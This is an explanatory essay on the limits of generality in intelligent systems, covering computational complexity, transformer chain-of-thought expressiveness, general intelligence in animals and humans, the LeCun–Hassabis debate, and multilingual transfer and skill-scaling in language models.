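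Suppose that every problem solvable in about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, or in some fixed power of that, had circuits at least one gate smaller than the hardest functions need. Williams shows that even this small gain in efficiency would imply that P and NP are different. If they were the same, an exponential-time program could find and compute one of the hardest functions, which has no smaller circuit.

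Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers used a program called Concorde to find a round trip through 85,900 points in a circuit-layout problem and prove that none was shorter. So if a task is NP-hard, that is good evidence that no system will perform it efficiently in every case, but weak evidence that a system will fail on the cases it is given.

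### Patterns that are simple but hard to learn

Learning can also take too long, even when the pattern is simple and there is plenty of data. Suppose each input is a random string of 100 bits, and its label is 1 if a secret set of positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, a string that begins 1011 has three 1s in those positions, so its label is 1. Such a function is called a *parity*.

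The task is easy when all the labels are correct. Each example gives a linear equation about the secret set, and a little over 100 examples are usually enough to solve for the set with standard algebra. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, this method fails because it combines many equations and their errors accumulate.

With 300 examples, the data still contain enough information to identify the true set, because it agrees with about 270 labels and it is very unlikely that any other set agrees with as many. But there are 2<sup>100</sup> sets to check, far too many for any computer. A learner can't approach the answer gradually either, because a guess that is wrong about a single position predicts the labels no better than a coin toss.

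Some known methods are faster than checking every set, but none is efficient. Researchers expect that no efficient method exists, though this too is unproven, and cryptographers have designed codes that are secure only if that expectation is correct. Specifying the secret set takes only 100 bits, so a learner that always picks the simplest rule would do well on this problem given unlimited time. Efficient learning therefore requires more than regularity in the real world, because a learner must also be able to find the regularities in a reasonable time.

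### Universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that, for every problem whose solutions a computer can check, is in one sense almost as fast as the best program. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. A program ℓ bits long gets about 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the running time. If some program finds a solution in *t* steps, Levin's search finds one in about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × *t* steps, plus the time for checking.

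The factor 2<sup>ℓ</sup> doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so by the usual standard of complexity theory the search is as efficient as the best program. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever they exist. But the factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10<sup>301</sup> for a 1,000-bit program, which is only 125 bytes long.

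Hutter published a method in 2002 that reduces the factor to about 5 on long enough inputs. It searches for proofs that a program computes the right function within a given time, and runs the fastest such program it has found. But the search adds time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest useful proof is 1,000 bits long, the method may need on the order of 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps to find it.

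Neither method contradicts the claim that no system is efficient at everything. A task with no fast program remains slow, and for other tasks the constants are too large for any real machine. Giving more time to the programs most likely to be useful could reduce Levin's factor, and would be a form of inductive bias. But however the time is divided, at most 1,000 programs can each get a thousandth of it or more, so nearly all programs must get less. A single program with a large share may still perform many tasks, so this limit doesn't require the system to be narrow.

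### What a transformer can compute for each token

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A longer text requires more arithmetic in each layer but no additional layers, so the longest chain of dependent operations stays the same length.

This matters for tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after repeated shuffling. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If a standard but unproven conjecture is true, such circuits cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed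 number of states, such as the possible arrangements of the cups.

A model can get round this by writing out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes before it answers.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of *n* tokens | What transformers can solve |
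|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of constant-depth circuits |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need memory proportional to log *n*; no concrete example of a gain is known |
| About *n* | Problems that require following any finite-state machine, and some others |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer uses attention to work out what is on the tape from its earlier tokens. The construction requires an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. It proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

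They also prove an upper limit on what transformers can compute. If a transformer writes *t* tokens on an input of length *n*, an ordinary computer can imitate it in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time hierarchy theorem then implies, without any unproven conjecture, that there are problems no transformer can solve in a polynomial number of tokens. For a problem that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, an input of length 100 would need around 2<sup>50</sup> tokens, or about a thousand trillion.

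### Erasing the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the cup problem by training small transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements, including a version with 60 possible arrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out the running result after every rearrangement solved sequences of every length. Erasing these results before the model answered reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Models trained to answer without writing out running results did well on short sequences, but their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences got longer, though models with more layers handled longer sequences before this happened.

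The team also tested reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did.

These results are harder to interpret than those for the small models, because nobody knows how well a transformer without a chain could do on the mathematics problems. A finished chain often contains the answer, so a model may lose accuracy simply because it can no longer copy the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The experiment shows that these models rely on their chains, but not that every problem required one.

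### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) propose that progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but extra processors can fill in the easy puzzles simultaneously, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

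They call a problem *inherently serial* if no polynomial-size circuit can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log *n*. This is stricter than requiring more than constant depth. The cup problem isn't inherently serial, because one can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, reducing 128 shuffles to one in seven rounds.

It is widely believed but unproven that some problems in P are inherently serial. If so, a standard example is working out a circuit's output from a description of its gates and inputs. Another is predicting Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is on or off and eight simple rules determine the next row from each cell and its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out universal computation. A table of precomputed patterns can skip several rows at a time, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the difficulty when they argue that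 predicting a distant row requires simulating every row before it. But under the assumption, no shortcut can reduce the number of rounds from *n* to something like log *n* without an enormous number of processors.

Liu and colleagues extend the hypothesis to colliding particles, sequences of decisions and mathematical questions. Some experiments fit it. When models were limited to the same number of tokens on mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones. When networks learned to move a simulated humanoid, one with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units. Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, remain subject to the limit even when they take more steps, if the network inside them has constant depth. The proof assumes that the network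 is well trained for its usual objective and that the output doesn't grow more complex.

These comparisons show that serial steps helped on particular tasks, but they don't establish that the tasks are inherently serial. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theory concerns the general case, and a parallel method may solve most instances that arise in practice or give a good enough approximation.

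When a task requires a long sequence of steps, adding processors has limited benefit. If a tenth of a program's running time goes on steps that must follow one another, extra processors can never make the program more than ten times as fast. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) notes that current chips are also poorly suited to such work because they are designed for tasks that divide into many independent parts.

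## How general animals and human beings are

Brains have finite time, memory and energy, so the limits on computation apply to them too. Within those limits, a brain could be anything from a collection of separate skills to a system that copes with many kinds of problem. The digging wasp is close to the first extreme. It measures a hole in a fixed series of actions before putting a larva and some prey inside, and if anything interrupts it, it has to start again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) use the wasp as a contrast in *The evolution of general intelligence*, their review of whether other animals have more flexible minds.

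### Do animals that do well on one test do well on others?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*, calculated to account for as much of the variation in people's scores as possible. Burkart and colleagues estimate that it accounts for around 40% of the variation, while Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) put the figure at about half in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. The rest comes from narrower groups of abilities and from the individual tests.

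Researchers have looked for the same pattern in animals. A standard set of tests for mice covers learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, solving a maze, telling smells apart and navigating in water. In most rodent studies, one factor explains 30% to 40% of the variation. Results for other animals are more mixed, as these examples from Burkart and colleagues' review show.

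| Animals | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | 5 | One factor explains 38% of the variation |
| 30 rhesus macaques | 6 | One factor explains 48% |
| 22 cotton-top tamarins | 11 | A general factor and no narrower ones |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 | A general factor, about half of it heritable |
| 106 chimpanzees | 15 | Two factors, neither of them general |
| 68 border collies | 6 | One factor explains 17% |
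| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 | One factor explains 34% |

The two chimpanzee studies used versions of the same tests but reached different conclusions, partly because of a common statistical step called rotation. Rotation splits the variation into more distinct factors, and it made the general factor seem to disappear in the data from the 99 chimpanzees.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided this problem by using the correlations between pairs of tests. The average of 555 correlations was only 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that level, an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

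The low correlation may seem to conflict with factors that explain a third of the variation, but the two are compatible. If an animal takes *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first factor in the usual analysis explains a share of

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

With six uncorrelated tests, the first principal component still explains 17% of the variance, because each test accounts for a sixth of the total. With an average correlation of 0.185, it explains 32%. A human study with twelve tests needs an average correlation of about 0.35 to reach 40%. Similar percentages can therefore come from quite different correlations, so the correlations are the better basis for comparing animals with people.

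Studies that correlate animals' performance across tasks typically involve fewer than 20 animals. Such small samples make the percentages even less reliable, because a few correlations will be high by chance and the analysis will reflect them. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, lists three earlier studies in which 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25.

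Unreliable tests have the opposite effect and hide real correlations. A bird may fail a test because it is distracted or not hungry, and do better the next day. Troisi et al. (2021) cite a meta-analysis that put the repeatability of animals' scores on cognitive tests at 0.15 to 0.28, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent differences between individuals. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.25 and the abilities behind them have a correlation of 0.7, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.7 × √(0.25 × 0.25), or about 0.18. The true correlation between animals' abilities could therefore be much stronger than Poirier and colleagues' average, but finding out how much stronger would require more reliable tests.

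### What a general factor measures

Even a strong general factor would not show that an animal is general. If ten computers ran the same chess program at different speeds, the fastest would do best in openings, middle games and endgames. One factor would explain nearly all the differences between them, although none of them could do anything except play chess. The factor *g* is a property of a population and does not measure how general any one member is, as Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), the source of the maze and smell results described earlier.

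It is also unclear what produces the factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction and deny that it explains how minds work or evolved. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that a set of tests can produce a general factor without any truly general ability if, for example, they all depend on learning by association, because good associative learners will do well on every test. Burkart and colleagues describe another model, in which mental abilities start out independent and help one another develop, as a better memory might help a child learn words. The scores then become correlated even though no single ability lies behind them all.

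Evidence from mice partly answers these doubts. Mice with high general scores were also better at reasoning by exclusion, inferring what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out meanings already assigned to other items. Training mice's working memory raised their general scores, mostly by improving their attention. In a sample of 43 mice, general activity, fear and physical ability did not explain the factor. Mice that explored more had higher scores, but a drug that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving scores. These results suggest that the factor reflects something about how mice attend and learn, although the tests cover a small range of tasks.

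Comparisons between species have produced larger effects. One analysis of 24 groups of primates and nine kinds of experiment found that a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species' rankings, and species with larger brains tended to rank higher. But *A Modular Mind* compared 99 individual animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that this is because individual scores are noisier than species averages, and because some of the species were too similar for a general difference to show.

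Brain size is a poor guide outside such comparisons. According to Aellen et al., some fish match primates at counting and at waiting for a better reward, although fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates have brains about ten times smaller for their body size than mammals and birds. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for a bird. A small brain can evidently support some demanding abilities, but tests of one ability at a time cannot show how many it can support at once.

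### Speed, accuracy and flexibility

A brain that gets better at one thing may get worse at another. In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) organise these trade-offs around four properties: performance (producing the intended result), efficiency (using few resources), robustness (withstanding damage and disturbance) and flexibility (coping with a wide range of inputs).

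The best-known conflict is between speed and accuracy, which researchers have found in many species and in tasks from telling images apart to avoiding predators. Many models explain it by treating a decision as the result of repeated noisy observations. Suppose an animal is deciding which of two patches has more food, each glance favours the right patch 60% of the time, and the animal goes with the majority. It chooses correctly 73% of the time after nine glances, 85% after 25 and about 98% after 101. Each gain takes more time than the last, and a predator may arrive before the animal has finished looking.

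Flexible behavior takes more computation. An animal can learn from experience that a certain action usually works. Relying on that knowledge takes little effort, but the animal adapts slowly when conditions change. It can also learn how its surroundings work and calculate the consequences of each option, which takes longer but works for goals it has never had before. Beth, who learned her new town from a map, used the second method.

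According to Burkart and colleagues, an animal that has to cope with anything must pick out what is relevant from everything it can sense, choose among an exponentially growing number of possible actions, and do both quickly. Evolved inductive biases make this easier. A hungry animal may notice small red objects, and some animals learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. Many young animals also attend to whatever their mothers are handling and copy what successful adults do. Copying is an especially flexible bias because what is copied can change within a generation.

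With practice, a slow and effortful skill can become fast and automatic. Burkart and colleagues call the result a secondary module, to distinguish it from an evolved one. Learned shortcuts for solving algebraic equations are one example. Similarly, chimpanzees in communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees elsewhere do not. So an adult animal that performs one task quickly and rigidly wasn't necessarily born a specialist.

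Trade-offs like these hold when resources are fixed, so they don't contradict the positive correlations between test scores. A family that spends more on rent has less for food, but a family with a higher income can spend more on both. Similarly, people with better attention or healthier brains may do better at everything, though each still has to trade speed against accuracy.

### Why people can't do everything at once

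A brain that can perform many tasks may be unable to perform two of them at the same time. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen attribute this limit to tasks sharing internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things such as a colour or a word.

The Stroop task is a standard example of two tasks that share part of a system. People see the name of a colour printed in ink that may be a different colour, and they either read the word or name the ink. Both tasks use the same spoken words, so someone who has already learned to say "red" when shown a tomato can learn to read "red" more quickly, because they only need to connect the printed letters to a response they already have. But if the word "red" appears in green ink and the person tries to do both tasks at once, the two answers compete for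 the same part of the system.

Tasks can also interfere indirectly, even when they use different inputs and outputs. Pointing to a place that matches a word interferes with naming the word's ink colour aloud, because attending to the word also activates the practised habit of reading it aloud. As more tasks share representations, fewer combinations of tasks are free of conflict. Separate pathways for each task would solve the problem, but the brain would have to learn each one from scratch. Musslick and Cohen argue that doing one demanding thing at a time may be a reasonable trade-off for learning quickly.

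The limit on multitasking restricts what a person can do in a given minute, which matters a great deal to a pilot. It affects generality much less, because people can do most of their tasks one after another. If Musslick and Cohen are right, the limit is partly a side effect of sharing representations between tasks, which also makes people adaptable.

### The energy budget

A human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, roughly 15 to 20 watts. Peter Lennie estimated in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) that signaling between nerve cells uses so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1% of the cells in the cortex can be highly active at once. A person therefore can't get more done by running the whole cortex at full power.

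Del Giudice and Crespi point out that every extra component takes energy to build, maintain and operate, and that a heavier brain is harder to carry. Greater precision also takes more energy. Nerve cells that handle high-pitched sounds have to signal faster than those for sight or smell, so they need thicker fibres that use more energy. In evolutionary simulations, selection for connections that use fewer resources was enough to produce networks of separate clusters, even when nothing rewarded specialisation directly.

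Burkart and colleagues see this as one reason why general abilities might evolve less easily than specific ones. General abilities may need disproportionately large amounts of tissue that takes a lot of energy to maintain, and they benefit the animal less reliably. A bird that stores food can benefit from a better memory for places without becoming any better at solving other problems. General learning is useful when conditions change too unpredictably for evolution to supply a fixed solution.

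### Specialists and generalists in ecology

Goldfeder and colleagues extend the argument from brains to whole organisms. They hold that an organism adapted to several environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them, and that natural selection therefore tends to favour specialists. If this were a general law, adapting to more environments would always bring some disadvantage.

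The ecological evidence is less clear-cut. A 2012 review of insects and their food plants by Matthew Forister and colleagues, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, also reported that more complicated theories were replacing those based on simple genetic trade-offs. In the same year, Susanna Remold's *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master of all* addressed "no-cost generalism", in which a generalist does as well as a specialist in an environment they share. Remold asked why specialists should exist if such generalists can evolve.

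Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* on glucose. If an organism had to give up breadth to get better at one task, these bacteria should have become worse at growing on other foods as they improved on glucose. In a 2014 paper in *PLoS Biology*, Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx measured how fast the bacteria grew on a range of foods after 50,000 generations. Declines were much less common than earlier work had suggested, and growth on many of the other foods had improved. The populations with high mutation rates had lost the most. Leiby and Marx concluded that most of the losses came from harmful mutations accumulating in genes for unused abilities, not from a trade-off between growing well on glucose and growing well on other foods.

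So an organism can be narrow because breadth reduced its performance, or because nothing in its surroundings maintained its other abilities. Only the first reason involves a trade-off between breadth and performance. The bacteria show that finding many specialists in nature isn't enough to prove such a trade-off, but breadth may still have drawbacks for brains, which need tissue and time in ways that a bacterium doesn't.

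### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because the phrase refers to human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His main example was chess. He argued that people are bad at it because good play requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small and human thought too slow to do this. He also pointed out that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

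Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

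LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation. But he thought that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations, and that this matters whenever resources are limited, as in chess. He compared the brain to a two-layer neural network, which in theory can approximate almost any function but for most interesting functions would need too many units to be practical.

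Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors developed this reply in 2026. They doubt that brains are even approximately universal, but argue that universality would make no difference, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. They also reject two common arguments for human generality: that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, and that people can train for almost any profession. They say both arguments are circular because they rely on a definition of generality based on what humans do. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, seems good at chess only because we compare him with other people.

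### What is verbal and what is factual

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis has defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", so humans qualify by definition. LeCun measures people against all possible computations, a standard that no system can meet, as the count of functions on the optic nerve showed. We learn nothing new about people from either result. Both men accept that finite systems specialise and that machines play chess better than people do. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is most of what Hassabis wants to defend.

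Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't support his argument much, because a laptop that only ever runs Stockfish is universal in the same sense. LeCun's point about efficiency is also sound. A fast computer can do a billion steps in a second, but someone working on paper at one step per second would need almost 32 years without sleep. The ability to compute anything also doesn't imply the ability to learn anything. Legg showed that every predictor a computer can run fails on some sequence that another program can produce, and this would apply to a brain that worked like a Turing machine. This leaves a weaker claim, that for each learnable task some brain-like system could be set up to learn it.

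Hassabis himself doesn't seem to think universality is enough for AGI. He described current AI models as approximate Turing machines too, yet in January 2026 he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before AGI, and put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50% (Fortune, 2026). Whatever he thinks is missing must be something other than the ability to compute anything in principle.

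The chess example is weaker than LeCun suggests. Losing to Stockfish is evidence of how well people play chess, not of how general they are. Someone who plays chess at a modest level, cooks, argues, drives and fills in tax forms is competent at a wide range of tasks. To show that people are narrow, one would have to test them on many tasks of similar difficulty, some unlike anything our ancestors did, and find that they do far worse on those. Del Giudice and Crespi's framework suggests that a graph of the results would show a tall, thin curve for a specialist and a lower, broader one for a generalist.

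Nobody has run that test on a fair sample of tasks, and the blind-spot argument explains why it would be hard. People write the tests, and they tend to write ones that somebody can pass. Even chess is a game people designed for people to play. Still, some gaps are easy to see. Most people can't multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, find their way by echoes as a bat does, or pick out the secret set in the noisy parity problem. These failures show that human generality is limited in ways that matter outside mathematics. They also undermine the claim that people can't perceive their limits, since we can describe these tasks and often build machines to do them.

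The evidence suggests that human generality is a matter of degree. People can learn a far wider range of tasks than any other animal researchers have tested, including many tasks that did not exist when human brains evolved. But they do many useful computations poorly or not at all, often because their speed, memory and attention are limited.

### Writing, tools and other people

Hassabis's strongest evidence is the things people have invented, but these are the work of groups. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no one person designed them all or could have. The relevant individual ability is learning one part of such a project from others.

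Children are already good at learning from others by the age of two. Researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but they did better than both ape species on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration and following what someone else was looking at or trying to do. Burkart and colleagues, who describe this study, favour the view that general intelligence evolved together with social learning, since even an animal that copies usually has to practise on its own afterwards. On this view, a good part of the gap between adult humans and chimpanzees comes from what children later learn from other people.

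Writing adds memory, which further extends the range of tasks people can do. Most people can't multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but on paper the problem becomes 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a careful schoolchild could finish in an afternoon. The paper works roughly like a Turing machine's tape. It adds no speed, so it helps most with tasks that are too big to hold in mind but don't need many steps.

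Tools can give people more speed and additional senses. A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves from a phone can beat Carlsen, though it would be odd to say the beginner had become good at chess. Whether to count such tools depends on the question. They belong in a comparison of what two people can get done at work, but not in a study of brains. Comparisons with AI should apply the same rule to both sides, so if a language model can run code, a fair human opponent would have a computer.

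Division of labour lets a group master more skills than one person has time to learn. Forty years of full-time work is about 80,000 hours. If a profession takes 10,000 hours to learn, one person could learn eight but would have no working time left to practise them. Eight people could learn one each and spend most of their careers using it. Each would be narrower than a person who dabbled in all eight, but the group would be broader and more capable. In practice, a group's range is always smaller than the sum of its members' skills, because they have to find one another, explain what they need and check work they don't fully understand.

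No amount of cooperation makes a hard computation easy. If eight billion people worked in parallel and each checked one selection per second, they would need about five trillion years to check every possible selection from a list of 100 items.

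## How one AI model comes to do many tasks

A group of people can do more kinds of tasks when its members specialize, but a language model has to hold all its skills in one set of parameters. It learns most of them from one training task, predicting the next token of a text.

### One exercise, many skills

People write about almost everything they do, so predicting their writing well takes many different abilities. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, so a model with limited capacity does better to learn how to add than to memorise every answer. Continuing a conversation between two physicists requires some physics, and continuing a Portuguese recipe requires Portuguese and some idea of how food cooks.

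These skills affect one another because training on any text adjusts the same parameters. Suppose the model would predict an English text better if one parameter rose by 0.3, and a French text better if it rose by 0.2. The training program adds the two changes and raises the parameter by 0.5, which helps with both. If the French text instead needs the parameter to fall by 0.2, the parameter rises by only 0.1, so English improves more slowly and French gets worse. Researchers call the effect of learning one task on performance at another *transfer*, or *negative transfer* (also called interference) when it is harmful.

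Transfer can make a broad set of tasks easier to learn than a single task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to find the parity of 16 secret positions in a string of 64 random bits. None of 40 networks learned this task from two billion examples. When the team added four easier tasks, each to find the parity of four of the same 16 positions, 27 of the 40 networks learned the original task, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably learned the four small parities first and then only had to combine the four results.

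The team calls this task "fairly contrived" and points out that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail when it leaves out the parts a skill is built from, but not how many useful skills are like this.

### Adding languages to one model

Languages are a convenient test of transfer because researchers can add them one at a time. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. To see how one language affects another, the researchers compared a model trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language with a model trained on an equal mix of that language and a second one. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to reach the same error, it has used the same 42 billion tokens of the original language, so the added language has neither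 helped nor hurt. If it needs fewer, the added language has helped, which is called positive transfer.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. A shared script reduced interference between languages but usually didn't remove it. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, on a scale where 0 means no effect and negative scores mean interference. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A.

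A model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as its developers add more, which researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, attributes this to competition for parameters and notes that languages with little text can still gain a lot from similar languages with more. Longpre and colleagues fitted both effects with one formula:

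L = L<sub>∞</sub> + A *K*<sup>φ</sup>/*N*<sup>α</sup> + B *K*<sup>ψ</sup>/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the model's error on one language, *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens per language. The other symbols are fitted constants, and the important ones are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. As languages are added, the model needs more parameters because φ is positive, but slightly less text in each language because ψ is negative.

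To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it rises about 3.8 times. Training four separate models would take four times as much compute. The broad model saves very little training compute, but it has only about 35% as many parameters as the four separate models combined.

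The loss in performance is much larger on other tasks. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) trained a model to turn informal spellings into standard ones. Performance peaked at an average of only 2.5 training languages, and with 12 languages it had fallen by about 40%, even with more data. It fell by 52% when the total amount of text stayed fixed, so the added data didn't cause the drop. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of too few parameters, interference between languages, and less training on each language.

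In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), by contrast, adding languages kept improving accuracy on mathematics. The largest gain came from adding a second language to English, after which the fitted curve rose only from about 57.8% with two languages to 58.6% with four. The same problems appeared in each language, so with each new language the model practised the same reasoning in different words.

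Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue for specialised AI, cite negative transfer as one reason that breadth reduces performance. The language experiments show such a loss, but its size varies a great deal with the task. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) also proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore requires no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. Trained models still got worse, by amounts that depended on data, compute and the method of evaluation. So at least some of the interference seems to come from how developers currently train models. The proof doesn't cover the other things a model has to learn about a language, such as its vocabulary.

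### Learning skills in order of need

A larger model can hold more skills, but its size doesn't explain which ones it adds. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the skills it needs most often first. They also assumed that if skills are ranked by how often the model needs them, this frequency falls as a power of rank.

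Suppose the need for the *k*th commonest skill falls as 1/*k*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is π²/6, so the share of predictions that need skill *k* is

*p*<sub>k</sub> = (6/π²) / *k*²

The most common skill accounts for 60.8% of all need, the tenth most common for 0.6%, and the hundredth for 0.006%. A model with the 10 most common skills leaves 5.8% of need uncovered, and one with the 100 most common skills leaves 0.6%.

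In general, if need falls as 1/*k*<sup>α+1</sup>, the uncovered share after *n* skills falls roughly as 1/*n*<sup>α</sup>. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size, so the model's avoidable error falls smoothly as a power of its size, as scaling laws describe.

Data requirements grow faster than parameter requirements. Suppose a model learns a skill only after seeing 1,000 examples that use it. If the need for the *k*th skill falls as 1/*k*², it takes about 160,000 examples to include 1,000 that use the tenth skill, and about 16 million to include 1,000 that use the hundredth. Learning ten times as many skills therefore requires ten times as many parameters but a hundred times as much data.

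In real language models, the fall seems far slower than 1/*k*². Michaud and colleagues found that error in Pythia, a family of openly available models, fell with model size at a rate that implies α = 0.083.

| Skills learned | Need left uncovered if it falls as 1/*k*² | If it falls as 1/*k*<sup>1.083</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

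In the last column, having ten times as many skills reduces the uncovered need by only about 17%, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many. A model can therefore become much broader while its average error falls only slightly. Going from 100 skills to 1,000 modestly improves predictions of ordinary text, because the new skills are rarely needed there. On a task distribution that weights every skill equally, the same step multiplies the model's coverage by ten.

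### What supports the account, and what counts against it

Michaud and colleagues first tested the account on 500 parity tasks whose frequency fell as a power of their rank. As they enlarged the network or the training set, the network learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The error on each task dropped suddenly, but the drops occurred at different network or training set sizes, so the average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the test used data designed to suit it.

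The evidence from language is weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how training on each one would change the model's parameters. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the account predicts 1.08. The measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it is consistent with the prediction but also with many other values.

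*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models learn tasks in a similar order. The researchers followed 91 simple tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying appeared first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though developers had trained them on different data. It was consistent only when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy, and not when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best score.

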